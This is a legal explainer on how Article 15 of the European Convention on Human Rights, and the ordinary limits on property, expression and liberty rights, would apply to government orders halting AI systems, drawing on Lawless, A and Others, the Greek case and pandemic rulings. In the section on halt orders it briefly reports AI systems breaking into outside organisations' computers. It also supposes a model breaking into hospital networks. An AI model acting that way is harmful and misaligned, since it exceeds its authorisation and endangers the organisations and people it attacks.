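# Emergency derogation under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and orders to halt AI systems

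## What Article 15 allows, and the two leading cases

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a treaty, signed in 1950, in which European states agree to secure certain rights for everyone within their jurisdiction. These include the rights to life, liberty, a fair trial, freedom of expression and, through a later protocol, property. The treaty belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The Council had 46 member states in May 2026, according to *European Convention on Human Rights*, a page of posts on the EJIL: Talk! international-law blog.

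Anyone who believes that a state has breached their Convention rights can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court), normally after trying the national courts. Companies can too. Dareskizb Ltd, for example, brought a case against Armenia that depended partly on Article 15, and the Court decided it in 2021. Small chambers of judges decide most cases, and the Grand Chamber of 17 judges hears the most important ones. Until the late 1990s, the European Commission of Human Rights, a separate body unrelated to the EU's European Commission, examined cases first. The Court still relies on some of the former Commission's reports about emergencies.

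In ordinary times, a government may limit several Convention rights, for example by restricting expression or controlling the use of property, if the restriction is proportionate. This means roughly that it serves its aim, goes no further than necessary and does not do more harm than good. Article 15 is for situations in which these ordinary limits are not enough. It allows a state to derogate, which means to depart temporarily from some of its Convention obligations and give notice that it is doing so. The drafters took the wording from a draft United Nations text that later became Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023). The Court's registry, its permanent staff, wrote the guide to summarise the case law, and it does not bind the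 judges.

A valid derogation under Article 15 means only that a state does not breach the Convention by using an emergency power. The power itself, whether to detain people or to switch off an AI system, has to come from national law, not from Article 15. In both of the leading cases, a parliament had passed a law granting the power.

### The text

Paragraph 1 of Article 15 sets three conditions, all of which a state must meet. There must be a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may depart from its obligations only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Its measures must not be "inconsistent with its other obligations under international law".

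Most of the argument in the case law is about two tests. Under the threshold test, judges decide whether there was a war or a sufficiently grave emergency. Under the strict-necessity test, they decide whether the government's measures stayed within what that emergency required. On both, the Court gives national authorities wide room for judgment, which it calls the margin of appreciation, but it makes the final decision. It considers strict necessity only if the government passes the threshold test. In the Dareskizb case, Armenia had declared a state of emergency in its capital over post-election demonstrations. The Court found no proven threat to the life of the nation, so it did not consider whether the measures were necessary.

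The condition about other international obligations gets less attention, and for decades it made little practical difference. In *Lawless* neither side raised it, but the Court checked the point on its own initiative and found no conflict. In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), two men whom police had held in Northern Ireland argued that the ICCPR allows derogation only in an "officially proclaimed" emergency, and that the British government had proclaimed none. The Court declined to define those words authoritatively, but it thought a ministerial statement to the House of Commons fitted them well enough. In *Marshall v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the applicant pointed out that the UN Human Rights Committee had called the Northern Ireland powers excessive, but this did not persuade the Court.

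The condition has mattered more recently. In *Aydın Sefa Akay v. Türkiye*, decided in April 2024, the Court found Turkish measures inconsistent with the state's obligations on diplomatic immunity, according to the case summary on the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page. For an order against an AI company, the obvious candidates would be treaties on trade or the protection of foreign investment, since the company might well be foreign-owned. This is speculation from the condition's wording, and the rulings that the Court's guide collects under it concern the ICCPR and the law of armed conflict.

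Article 15 § 2 puts some rights out of reach. No emergency permits a state to derogate from:

- Article 2, the right to life, except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war
- Article 3, the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment
- Article 4 § 1, the ban on slavery and servitude
- Article 7, the rule that nobody may suffer punishment for an act that was not a crime when they did it

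Three later protocols also prohibit derogation from the abolition of the death penalty (Protocols 6 and 13) and the right not to be tried twice for the same offence (Protocol 7). States can still rely on exceptions built into a non-derogable right. For example, police may use lethal force where it is absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence.

Two of the rights on this list could matter in an AI emergency, though most seem remote from computing. Article 7 would prevent a government from prosecuting engineers for a training run that was lawful when they ran it, however grave the emergency that followed. If a shutdown of AI services disabled hospital software and patients died, their families could complain under Article 2, and a derogation would give the government no defence. Property and freedom of expression, the rights an AI company would be most likely to invoke, are not on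 the list.

Article 15 § 3 also requires the state to keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe "fully informed" of its measures and the reasons for them, and to report when they have ended. This makes the derogation public and informs the other member states. Governments usually write only that their measures "may" involve a derogation, so filing a notice does not concede that they do.

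A derogation also leaves the rest of the Convention in force. In 2001 the United Kingdom derogated only from Article 5 § 1, the core of the right to liberty. Its highest court could therefore hold that the measures taken under the derogation also broke Article 14, the ban on discrimination, which still applied.

### Lawless and A and Others

*Lawless v. Ireland* arose from a campaign by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an illegal armed group that wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland. From December 1956 armed groups attacked police barracks in the North, and an ambush near the border on the night of 3 July 1957 killed a policeman. On 8 July the Irish government brought into force a power under a 1940 Act that let ministers detain people without trial. Three days later police arrested Gerard Lawless, a builder's labourer from Dublin, as he was about to board a ship for England. He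 admitted that he had joined the IRA in January 1956 but said that he had since left. The government held him without charge from 13 July to 11 December 1957, mostly in a military camp with some 120 others, and released him after he gave a verbal promise to stay out of illegal activities. Ireland's Supreme Court had meanwhile refused to free him, and had added that it could not apply the Convention because parliament had never made it part of Irish law. In *Case of Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights agreed with Lawless that his detention did not comply with Article 5, since nobody had brought him before a judge. But it ruled unanimously for Ireland, holding that the country had faced a public emergency, that detention without trial, with the safeguards that surrounded it, was strictly required, and that the government had given proper notice.

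*A and Others v. the United Kingdom* arose from Britain's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government believed that foreign nationals in the country were running a support network for al-Qaeda, but it could not deport some of them because they risked torture or other ill-treatment at home. Parliament passed the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 in two weeks. Part 4 let a minister certify a foreigner as a suspected international terrorist and detain him indefinitely, although he could leave at any time for a country that would take him. The government used the power against sixteen people. Eleven of them later applied to Strasbourg, nine of whom had spent between about seventeen months and more than three years in custody at Belmarsh and other high-security sites. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in the Belmarsh judgment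 that the emergency was real but that the detention scheme was disproportionate and discriminatory. Its declaration did not oblige the government to release anyone, so the detainees applied to the Court, where the government unusually argued that the Lords had got the law wrong. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Grand Chamber agreed with the Lords. It accepted the emergency but found the measures disproportionate because they discriminated without justification between foreigners and British nationals when the threat came from both. It found a breach of Article 5 § 1 for the nine, but not for the other two, who had left early for Morocco and France. Compensation ran from €1,700 to €3,900 each, well below the Court's usual awards for unlawful detention, partly because the government had acted in good faith.

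Both governments passed the threshold test, but only Ireland passed the test of strict necessity. The facts of the cases differed, and so did the material before the judges. In 2009 they had a fully reasoned national ruling that the measures went too far, whereas in 1961 the Irish courts had not considered the Convention question. The different results therefore do not by themselves show that the Court had grown stricter.

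In both cases, the Court also began by asking whether Article 5 allowed the detention without a derogation, and it turned to Article 15 only after finding that it did not. The Court's guide describes this as the general order of analysis.

### Halt orders

A halt order is a binding government order to stop training, running or offering one or more AI systems. The Convention has no special category for such orders, and a halt order's reach could vary widely.

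A narrow order could require one company to stop training a particular model (the trained program behind a service such as a chatbot), take it offline, or both. This would affect the company and its customers. A broader order could forbid all training above a computing threshold, a fixed total amount of calculation. Services already on the market could continue, but every developer training at that scale would have to stop, including those not suspected of anything. The broadest order would shut down all AI services in a country, affecting hospitals, banks, newsrooms and private users who have no connection with whatever prompted the order.

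Governments might consider ordering a halt to an AI system in 2026 because AI developers disclosed incidents that year in which their systems had broken into outside organisations' computers, and because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. A government might also suspect, before anyone can prove it, that a system could do damage on a national scale.

A halt order would differ from the measures in *Lawless* and *A and Others*, which were both about detention. The right to liberty is unusual because Article 5 permits detention only on a closed list of grounds. In *A and Others* the British government argued that Article 5 let it balance a suspect's liberty against public safety, and the Grand Chamber rejected that argument. Only a valid derogation could justify a detention that did not fit the list. A halt order would mainly affect property, business and speech, where the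 Convention already allows a good deal of balancing. The two judgments are still the best guide to what the Article 15 tests mean, but a state that issued a halt order might need Article 15 less than Ireland or the United Kingdom did.

### Has Article 15 ever been about AI?

Apparently not, though the evidence is better for court rulings than for derogations.

The 2023 edition of the Court's guide to Article 15 cites about forty cases, and none concerns AI. They deal with terrorism, armed conflict, an attempted coup, street protests and, once, a Covid-19 lockdown. The French edition of August 2025, the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l’article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l’homme* (2025), adds the terrorist attacks in France between 2015 and 2017 to the emergencies that the Court has accepted. The Court has since dated its guide 31 August 2026, and its Article 15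 page lists three cases as updates: *Akay*, on diplomatic immunity; *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), on home curfews that the French authorities imposed on suspected violent protesters during a climate summit; and *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), on an insult to the head of state. The guide is a selection of leading and recent cases, so it could have left out a minor decision, though a first ruling on AI under Article 15 would hardly be minor.

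Derogations are harder to be sure about. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) lists the states that had derogated up to February of that year. Ten did so over Covid-19 in March and April 2020, including Latvia and San Marino. Ukraine derogated in 2015, citing the emergency situation in the country. The factsheet also lists other derogations by Albania, Armenia, France, Georgia, Greece, Ireland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It lists no derogation made because of AI.

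The lack of a ruling proves little about the years since then, because judgments come long after notices. Almost four years passed between Ireland's letter to the Secretary General and the judgment in *Lawless*, and just over seven between the British notice and the judgment in *A and Others*. If a government had derogated over an AI system in 2025 or 2026, the notice would be in the Council of Europe's treaty register well before any judge in Strasbourg ruled on the derogation.

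## Whether a halt order would need a derogation at all

A government could derogate over an AI system and never get a ruling on the derogation, because the European Court of Human Rights turns to Article 15 only if the ordinary right does not already permit the measure. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), two of the eleven detainees had left Britain, one after three days in custody and the other after just under three months. The Court accepted that officials had still been establishing the two men's nationalities and looking for somewhere to send them. Article 5 ordinarily permits detention with a view to deportation, so the derogation did not matter for them. The other nine had no realistic prospect of deportation, so the government could defend their detention only through Article 15.

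A government also has to invoke its derogation before the European Court of Human Rights. In *Khlebik v. Ukraine* (2017), according to the Court's guide to Article 15, the judges did not assess a derogation because neither side had asked them to. In *A. and Others* the British government at first told the Court that it would not rely on its derogation, but changed its mind about three months before the hearing. The Court allowed this.

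The analysis of a halt order therefore begins with the rights it would affect and the limits each already allows. The rulings are about banks, bonds, detainees and lockdowns, so applying them to AI means arguing by analogy.

### Rights that permit balancing

An AI company would probably rely first on the right to property, which Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 gives to "every natural or legal person", including companies. Investors can also apply to the European Court of Human Rights if the state takes their shares, even if they are based abroad. Two of the applicants in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012) were investment funds from the Cayman Islands.

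A state deprives people of property when it takes the property away. It controls the use of property when the owners keep it but may not do certain things with it. In both cases the state must strike a "fair balance" between the general interest and the owner's rights, but the distinction affects compensation. In *Grainger* the Court repeated that taking property without paying a sum reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate, and that paying nothing is justifiable only in exceptional circumstances. For pandemic closures, however, where the owners kept their businesses but could not run them normally, the Court found no general requirement to compensate.

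An order to stop training a model or to take it offline looks like control of use, because the company keeps its computers and its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and can use them again when the order ends. An order to destroy the weights would look much more like deprivation. An indefinite halt might too, if the company owned little of value besides the model. A government that wants to stay within the ordinary law therefore has a reason to lock the weights away rather than delete them.

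A halt would also affect freedom of expression. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, so a researcher who loses a search tool, or a newsroom that loses its translation system, could complain without settling the open question of whose expression a chatbot's answer is. But Article 10 also allows restrictions that have a basis in law and are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. A government that suspected a model of breaking into hospital networks could easily cite one of these purposes. The dispute would be about proportionality, and the Court's rulings on website blocking suggest that the outcome would depend largely on how much lawful use the order prevented.

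Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, and allows restrictions for a similar list of purposes. It would matter mostly to individual users, such as someone who speaks with the help of an AI system. The Court has been willing to ease the ordinary standard under this article in a crisis. In *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, Jens Elo Rytter (2025) gives the example of *M.A. v. Denmark* (2021). After a surge in asylum claims in 2015, Denmark made some refugees wait three years before they could apply to bring their families. Earlier rulings suggested that refugees had a right to reunification if the family could not live together any other way. The Court accepted that a mass influx could justify suspending that right for a time, though not for three years. By analogy, a government could defend a short interruption of AI services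 under Article 8 more easily than a long one, without derogating.

Under Article 6, people whose civil rights are in dispute can have a court decide the matter, and the Court has long treated running a business as a civil right. Article 6 does not list purposes for which a state may restrict access to a court, but the Court accepts some implied limits as long as they do not destroy the essence of the right.

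Article 6 does not, however, guarantee access to a court that can overturn a law passed by parliament. The European Court of Human Rights repeated this in *Denim Retail S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia* (2026), a decision about businesses that had to close during the pandemic. If parliament banned all training above a computing threshold, developers might have little to complain about under Article 6. A company would have a much better case for a hearing if it received an order from a minister that named it and its model.

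### Why liberty is different

In *A. and Others*, the British government relied on "fair balance", which it called a principle underlying the whole Convention. The Grand Chamber would not apply that principle to detention outside the listed grounds, but the Court does apply it in property cases. The argument could therefore justify switching off a data centre, but it would fail as a justification for detaining, outside those grounds, the engineer who runs it.

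In most cases, a government could probably detain people who defy a halt order on the ordinary grounds in Article 5, without a derogation. Police can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion of an offence, so they could arrest an engineer who kept a model running if defying the order was a crime. Article 5 also permits detention for disobeying a court order. But a government would need a valid derogation to hold an engineer without charge because she knows how to restart the model and might do so, since Article 5 does not permit that kind of preventive detention.

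Immigration law would not help a state much in detaining foreign engineers. A state may detain someone with a view to deportation only while it is pursuing the deportation with due diligence. In *A. and Others* the government said it was keeping the possibility of deportation "under active review", and the Court found this too uncertain to count as pursuing deportation.

A government has milder options, such as barring engineers from a site or requiring them to report to the police. These would normally restrict freedom of movement rather than deprive anyone of liberty. Protocol No. 4 protects freedom of movement but allows proportionate limits.

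### Where a derogation would help

A derogation is most useful to a government when the ordinary limits on Convention rights do not permit the measure it wants to take. Detention without charge is the clearest case, while delayed access to a court is less clear. The implied limits on Article 6 would probably cover a closed hearing, or a delay of a few days while officials secured the system, but would be much less likely to cover an order that kept the company out of court for months. A government that wanted such an order would have to rely on Article 15, although the Court attaches weight to judicial review even in emergencies.

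A derogation adds least when an order tells one company to stop one model for a limited time and gives it reasons and a chance to challenge them. The rights to property, freedom of expression and private life can already be restricted in this way. Derogating could even be awkward for the government, because the former Commission held in the *Greek case* (1969) that an emergency exists only if ordinary restrictions are plainly inadequate.

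In the pandemic cases, the Court relied partly on the fact that the closures had not fallen only on a particular group. A company that had to stop while its competitors carried on could therefore more easily claim under the ordinary law that it bore an excessive burden. The government would need evidence about that company's system to answer the claim, but the dispute would still be about proportionality under the property article.

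### Two financial crises without a derogation

*Grainger* arose from the collapse of Northern Rock, a British bank that funded much of its mortgage lending by borrowing on the financial markets. In August 2007 it could no longer borrow enough. After the BBC reported a leak about its difficulties on 13 September, depositors withdrew £4.45 billion in three days, nearly a fifth of the bank's retail deposits. The Bank of England lent it some £27 billion by the end of the year, and the government could not find a private buyer on terms it considered acceptable. An Act allowing the Treasury to take over the bank became law on 21 February 2008, and the Treasury owned the shares the next morning.

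The scheme also required an independent valuer to price those shares on the assumption that the bank had no special state support and was already in administration, a form of insolvency. He concluded that the shareholders should get nothing, although the market had valued the company at about £379 million just before the takeover.

The shareholders accepted that the nationalisation was lawful and in the public interest, and disputed only the compensation. The Court unanimously declared their complaint manifestly ill-founded, without relying on Article 15. It gave the government a wide margin of appreciation because of the exceptional state of the financial sector, and said it would intervene only if the decision was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It considered the government entitled to refuse shareholders the value that public loans had created, because paying them would have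 encouraged other banks to count on a rescue.

*Grainger* is good evidence that a government can act against a company very quickly without derogating, but weaker evidence that it could take an AI company's model and pay nothing. Northern Rock's shares had value only because of state support, whereas an AI company might have been thriving until the government intervened.

Greece went further in 2012, when it was close to bankruptcy and forced private bondholders to accept new bonds of lower value. The applicants in *Mamatas and Others v. Greece* were 6,320 individuals who had refused the exchange, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *The “haircut” on bonds held by individuals* (2016). A new law let a large majority of creditors bind the rest, and the applicants lost 53.5% of the nominal value of their bonds. The Court unanimously found no violation. It reasoned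 that Greece would probably have been unable to pay the old bonds in full, and that the exchange had cut the national debt by about €107 billion.

Some of the bondholders also argued that Greece should have exempted small investors. The Court disagreed, partly because sorting the investors would have slowed an urgent operation. It also accepted that announcing an exemption would have set off a mass transfer of bonds into the exempt category. A government that halted all large training runs might make the same argument against exempting universities, for example, if developers could move their work there. It would need to show that this was a real danger, as Greece did with its bond market.

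Both cases were about money, an area where the Court gives governments particularly wide discretion. They are little indication of how it would treat an order that also cut millions of people off from a source of information.

### The pandemic

Covid-19 is a closer comparison for a broad halt order, since governments closed businesses across whole countries to prevent harm that had mostly not happened yet. Only ten of the 47 states that then belonged to the Council of Europe derogated. Italy, Spain, France and the United Kingdom were among those that responded without derogating.

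Romania, one of the ten, notified the Secretary General on 17 March 2020 and enclosed a presidential decree that restricted eight rights, including freedom of movement, private property and economic freedom, but not the right to liberty. From 24 March to 14 May, people could leave home only for listed reasons, such as work or buying essentials, and had to carry a document giving the reason. Cristian-Vasile Terheş, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, challenged this 52-day lockdown before the European Court of Human Rights in *Terheş v. Romania* (2021). He relied only on Article 5 § 1 and argued that the lockdown amounted to detention.

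The Court unanimously rejected the complaint. In a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, it said that nobody had put Terheş under individual surveillance, and that he did not claim to have lived in a cramped space or lost all social contact. Since Article 5 did not apply, the Court did not need to consider Romania's derogation, so the case leaves open whether Romania needed one for the restrictions on movement. The case suggests that a government could keep engineers away from a laboratory without "detaining" them, provided they could otherwise live more or less normally.

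Slovakia had not derogated, and its businesses challenged closures before the European Court of Human Rights. The first attempt, *Toromag, s.r.o. against Slovakia and 4 other applications* (2022), failed for reasons unrelated to the closures. Gym owners told the Court that they could not challenge the measures in any Slovak court, but did not mention that they had already filed constitutional complaints. The Court rejected their applications as an abuse.

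The European Court of Human Rights gave the leading decision in December 2025, in *Imrich Scheffer against Slovakia and 47 other applications* (2025), where none of the applications succeeded. Three judges applied the same reasoning in May 2026 in *Denim Retail*, which shows how much loss the Court was prepared to accept. One applicant could not open its ski lifts between 1 January and 18 April 2021. It estimated its lost income at about €178,000 and had received roughly €30,000 in public aid. Another, which had 68 bookshops and 15 cafés, claimed to have lost about €3.5 million in profits in 2021 and had received some €2.2 million in aid.

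The judges were not convinced that the closures had caused all of these losses, and they thought the companies should have measured them over a longer period. They also repeated the main point from *Scheffer*, that the pandemic could have had very serious consequences for society, the economy and the functioning of the state, and that governments therefore had a wide margin in choosing how to respond. The companies had not shown that they bore an excessive burden. Both sides agreed that Slovak law had offered no effective remedy against the closures, but this did not help the companies. The judges did not refer to Article 15.

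This is probably the best precedent for a government that wants to issue a broad halt order without derogating. The seriousness of the danger, which would support a derogation, also widened the government's margin under the ordinary property article. But an AI company could point to two differences. Slovakia paid substantial aid, which the Court counted in the government's favour. And by 2021 nobody could seriously doubt that the virus was dangerous, whereas a government might order an AI halt on suspicion.

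### Should more states have derogated?

Lawyers disagreed about this from the start. On 1 April 2020 Alan Greene argued on the legal blog Strasbourg Observers that states should use Article 15. He thought emergency powers had a bad name because of Carl Schmitt, the German theorist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. In Greene's view, people saw these powers as hostile to the legal order and overlooked their potential to protect it. The blog polled its readers the next day and reported on 3 April that the result was still quite close.

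The main argument for derogating is that it keeps exceptional measures apart from normal ones and makes the state account for them to the Secretary General. If a state claims instead that a national lockdown is an ordinary restriction, and the Court agrees, that may change what counts as ordinary in later cases. A critique of *Terheş* on Strasbourg Observers (2021) illustrates the concern. It accused the Court of comparing the lockdown with an underdeveloped idea of house arrest and of ignoring the lockdown's context and lack of safeguards. It argued that a 12-hour curfew might be acceptable under one set of rules and still amount to a deprivation of liberty under another with fewer protections.

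The argument against derogating is that the ordinary rights already allow for emergencies, so a state should not suspend what it can lawfully limit. Without a derogation, a government has to justify each restriction by the usual standard. If it derogates, it may treat the notice as permission for measures unrelated to the crisis, and the Court will defer heavily to the government when reviewing them.

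The decisions since 2020 support the legal position of the states that did not derogate, at least on business closures. For protest, the question remains open. In March 2022 a chamber found that Switzerland had breached freedom of assembly by banning public events early in the pandemic, and it pointed out that Switzerland had not derogated. As Rytter notes, the Grand Chamber later rejected the case because the applicant had not first used the remedies available in Switzerland.

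The concern about ordinary standards is harder to dismiss. In *M.A. v. Denmark* and the Slovak decisions, the Court gave governments more leeway under the ordinary rights because of a crisis. If it took the same approach to a nationwide AI shutdown, a government might win without having to prove that the life of the nation was threatened.

For a narrow order against one company, derogating would probably not be worth the trouble. For a shutdown of all AI services, or for any plan to detain people without charge, a government would have good reason to file a notice as a precaution. The notice would need to cover every right that the measures might restrict. Romania's decree did not restrict the right to liberty, so its derogation might not have covered the lockdown if the Court had decided that the lockdown was detention.

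## What "threatening the life of the nation" means

Filing a notice as a precaution helps a government only if judges later accept that there was a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". According to its guide, the Court has never had to interpret "war" in Article 15, and serious violence short of war would probably qualify as a public emergency anyway. Nearly all the argument has therefore been about what counts as such an emergency.

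### The definition in *Lawless*

The European Court of Human Rights defined the phrase in *Lawless* and still uses that definition. The judges thought the words had a clear ordinary meaning. They refer to "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency" that "affects the whole population" and is a "threat to the organised life of the community of which the State is composed".

The part about organised life matters most. The Court did not list what it includes, but it presumably means the things people can do only together, such as governing themselves, holding trials and supplying food and electricity. Under this definition, judges have to ask whether a society can go on functioning, which is a different question from how many of its members might die. Much of the later disagreement is about how far the answers to these two questions can differ.

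The French version of the definition describes a crisis or danger that is "exceptionnel et imminent", where the English has only "exceptional". *The Greek Case*, an October 1969 report of the former European Commission of Human Rights, points out that the French text of the judgment is the authentic one, so the word "imminent" must be given effect. The European Court of Human Rights' guide includes the word only in its French edition. The discrepancy makes little practical difference now, because the Court accepts in both languages that an emergency must be actual or imminent.

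In *Lawless* the Court held that the Irish government had "reasonably deduced" an emergency from three facts taken together. A secret army was operating in the Republic and using violence for unconstitutional ends. It was also operating outside the Republic, which seriously endangered relations with the United Kingdom. Terrorist activity had increased steadily and alarmingly from the autumn of 1956 through the first half of 1957.

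Most of this activity took place in Northern Ireland, outside the state that declared the emergency. The European Court of Human Rights described attacks on police barracks there, an explosion that closed the main railway line between Dublin and Belfast, three more explosions that damaged the same line a week later, and the ambush of July 1957. It mentioned two raids on explosives stores in the Republic. All the deaths in its account occurred in the North.

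The judges also accepted that the government had kept public institutions working "more or less normally" under ordinary legislation. The organised life of the Republic was apparently continuing, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "organised life". The Court answered that the ambush had revealed an imminent danger. The ambush happened just over a week before 12 July, when Protestant Orange processions take place across Northern Ireland and keeping the peace had often been difficult.

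So a threat to organised life can exist before anything has stopped working. The Court did not explain how attacks in Northern Ireland could have brought down the Republic's own institutions. Perhaps the judges feared reprisals or a wider conflict across the border. The former Commission had found an emergency only by a majority.

### Why the Greek colonels failed

Army officers seized power in Greece on 21 April 1967. Their government suspended parts of the constitution, and on 3 May it notified the Council of Europe that it was relying on Article 15 because of internal dangers to public order and the security of the state. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought cases against it. A sub-commission of the former Commission investigated and heard witnesses in Athens in March 1969.

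The European Commission of Human Rights' investigators took the *Lawless* definition and drew four requirements from it:

- The emergency must be actual or imminent.
- Its effects must involve the whole nation.
- It must threaten the continuance of the organised life of the community.
- It must be exceptional, in that the ordinary restrictions the Convention permits for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

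The Grand Chamber repeated these requirements in *A. and Others*, and they remain the standard list. It cited the original passage as § 113, the paragraph's number in the sub-commission's report. The Court's guide cites the same passage as § 153, probably its number in the full Commission's report of November 1969.

Under the requirement of exceptionality, whether an emergency exists depends partly on what the law already allows, a point *Lawless* did not spell out. A government that could deal with a danger through ordinary restrictions on assembly or property has no emergency in this sense, even if the danger is serious.

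To justify its derogation, Greece's military government cited the danger of a Communist takeover, a crisis of constitutional government and a breakdown of public order. The European Commission of Human Rights' investigators accepted that these claims had some basis. Greece had been politically unstable since July 1965, the Communists and their allies had become more active, and there had been some disorder. The investigators had to decide whether these problems together were serious enough to threaten the life of the nation. They placed the burden of proof on the Greek government but allowed it some margin of appreciation.

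The evidence of an armed uprising was very weak. The arms caches the government described were negligible in size and quality. The government also produced a plan of action attributed to its opponents, but the plan called for force only if the conservative government postponed the elections indefinitely or refused to give up power after losing them. The investigators thought that a government with access to every secret file in the country would have produced better evidence if a takeover had been coming.

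The evidence of disorder was not much stronger. The government submitted a list of 23 strikes from early 1967. Eight had lasted four hours or less, and only two, one by hospital staff and one at a furniture firm, had lasted more than two days. Ten days before the coup, police had cleared occupied university buildings in Salonica "in a few minutes", and they had not needed the army's help with demonstrations. The overthrown prime minister and his ministers for public order and defence all testified that there had been no emergency.

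The investigators also considered whether, after the elections due on 28 May, the Communists might have dominated a new coalition, the police might have lost control of the streets, and conscript soldiers might have refused to fire on crowds. They did not think such a coalition was likely. They added that the new regime had "neutralised" large numbers of Communists in a single day, which suggested that the Communists were incapable of organised action in a crisis. Two members reserved their opinion on the whole issue.

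The government also argued that the danger had continued after the coup. A security official gave the investigators a list of bombings, including 29 explosions in Athens between September 1967 and March 1969. But Greece's prime minister, Georgios Papadopoulos, had announced in March 1969 that the country faced no danger from any side. According to the Court's guide, the former Commission concluded that the evidence showed no public emergency that justified the derogation.

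The Greek decision is hard to reconcile with *Lawless* on the basis of institutions alone. Institutions were still working in both countries, which counted heavily against Greece but did not prevent Ireland from succeeding. Ireland probably succeeded because it could point to an armed organisation that was already killing people, whereas the colonels had mostly predicted violence that nobody was yet organising. The colonels had also caused the constitutional crisis themselves by overthrowing the government, which cannot have helped their case.

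### Regions, a coup and a night of protest

The Court has accepted emergencies in one part of a country, although the words "the whole population" suggest that these would not be enough. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), it accepted an emergency centred on Northern Ireland. It described terrorism there as a "particularly far-reaching and acute danger" to the United Kingdom's territorial integrity, the province's institutions and the lives of its people. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), it accepted an emergency in south-east Turkey, where the Kurdish armed group PKK was fighting the state.

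These two cases are weaker authority than they look because, according to the Court's guide, nobody disputed that an emergency existed in either of them. The Court therefore never had to answer an applicant who argued that people in Cornwall or Istanbul were living much as before. Declaring a regional emergency also has a drawback for the state, because the derogation covers only the territory it has named. In *Sakık and Others v. Turkey* (1997), the government could not use its derogation to defend measures it had taken elsewhere.

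The attempted military coup in Turkey in 2016 is a much easier case, because soldiers who try to overthrow a government threaten the life of the nation on almost any reading of the phrase. The Court accepted that the coup attempt amounted to such an emergency in two 2018 judgments about detained journalists, *Mehmet Hasan Altan* and *Şahin Alpay*, and has repeated the finding several times since.

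Armenia's 2008 emergency is more useful for finding the lower limit. On the morning of 1 March, police cleared several hundred people who had been camping in a Yerevan square after a presidential election. Clashes spread through the city and lasted until early the next day. Ten people died, eight of them civilians, according to another judgment on the same events, published on the legal database BAILII. The president declared a 20-day state of emergency in the capital, under which the authorities stopped an opposition newspaper from publishing.

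In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the government had not convincingly shown a threat to the life of the nation. According to a summary on the legal research site Lexploria, the Court found no evidence that violent protesters had carried anything more than improvised objects, although the government claimed that they had firearms. It also found no evidence that protesters had caused any of the deaths, even by accident. The Court accepted that the situation had been very tense and could have been a serious problem of public order, but that alone does not amount to a threat to the life of the nation.

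The authorities' own conduct also counted against them. According to a commentary on Strasbourg Observers, the protests had begun peacefully, and the Court found that the police had used unjustified and excessive force. The government had therefore helped to cause the violence it cited to justify the derogation. The Court did not rule out derogation in a crisis that the state has partly caused. An absolute bar would be hard to defend, since the public may need protection whoever is to blame. But a government in that position should expect more scepticism about its account of events.

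After rejecting the derogation, the Court examined the newspaper ban under the ordinary right to freedom of expression and found it unjustified. The ban had silenced dissenting opinions during a political dispute.

More people died in Yerevan that night than in all the incidents the Court described in *Lawless*, and they died in the capital of the state that declared the emergency. The number of deaths clearly does not settle whether an emergency threatens the life of the nation. Ireland faced an armed organisation that intended to continue its attacks, while the Armenian government could not prove that it faced one.

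### Lord Hoffmann's stricter reading

The Belmarsh judgment contains the best-known disagreement about the phrase. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a British tribunal that saw both the public and secret evidence, had found that al-Qaeda threatened the life of the nation in 2001. The House of Lords voted eight to one not to overturn that finding, although two of the eight, Lords Bingham and Scott, hesitated considerably.

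Lord Hope, who was in the majority, considered the public evidence ample. As the European Court of Human Rights later quoted him, he thought al-Qaeda could "inflict massive casualties and have a devastating effect on the functioning of the nation". He referred to both deaths and disruption, so he did not quite say that deaths alone are enough.

Lord Hoffmann disagreed about the kind of threat that Article 15 requires. He thought serious physical damage and loss of life were not enough by themselves, and that the danger had to threaten "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". He found no such threat, so he concluded that the government had not met the threshold for derogation.

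There are good reasons for his reading. The drafters wrote "the life of the nation", not "the lives of its people", and the *Lawless* definition also concerns organised life. A nation can survive terrible losses. If any credible plan to kill large numbers of people amounted to an emergency, a country with a permanent terrorist threat could be in a permanent emergency, and derogation would become routine.

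Lord Hoffmann's standard does not fit the cases in which the Court had already found an emergency. In *Lawless*, the Court accepted that Ireland faced one in 1957, although the country's institutions were working more or less normally and a campaign of cross-border raids was not going to end its existence as a civil community. If his standard is correct, the Court probably decided *Lawless* wrongly. The standard also has a practical problem, because by the time a government can show that its institutions are in danger, it may be too late to protect them.

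In *A. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights sided with the majority. It noted that it had previously considered "a much broader range of factors" than Lord Hoffmann allowed, and had found emergencies even where state institutions were not in the kind of danger he described. It gave weight to the views of the British government and Parliament, and significant weight to those of the national courts, even though it found it "striking" that no other Convention state had derogated over al-Qaeda.

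Under the Grand Chamber's ruling, a government does not have to prove a danger to the constitution or to the survival of society. But the court did not replace Lord Hoffmann's test with a precise one. It did not set a number of expected deaths that would be enough, or identify the factors in its "broader range".

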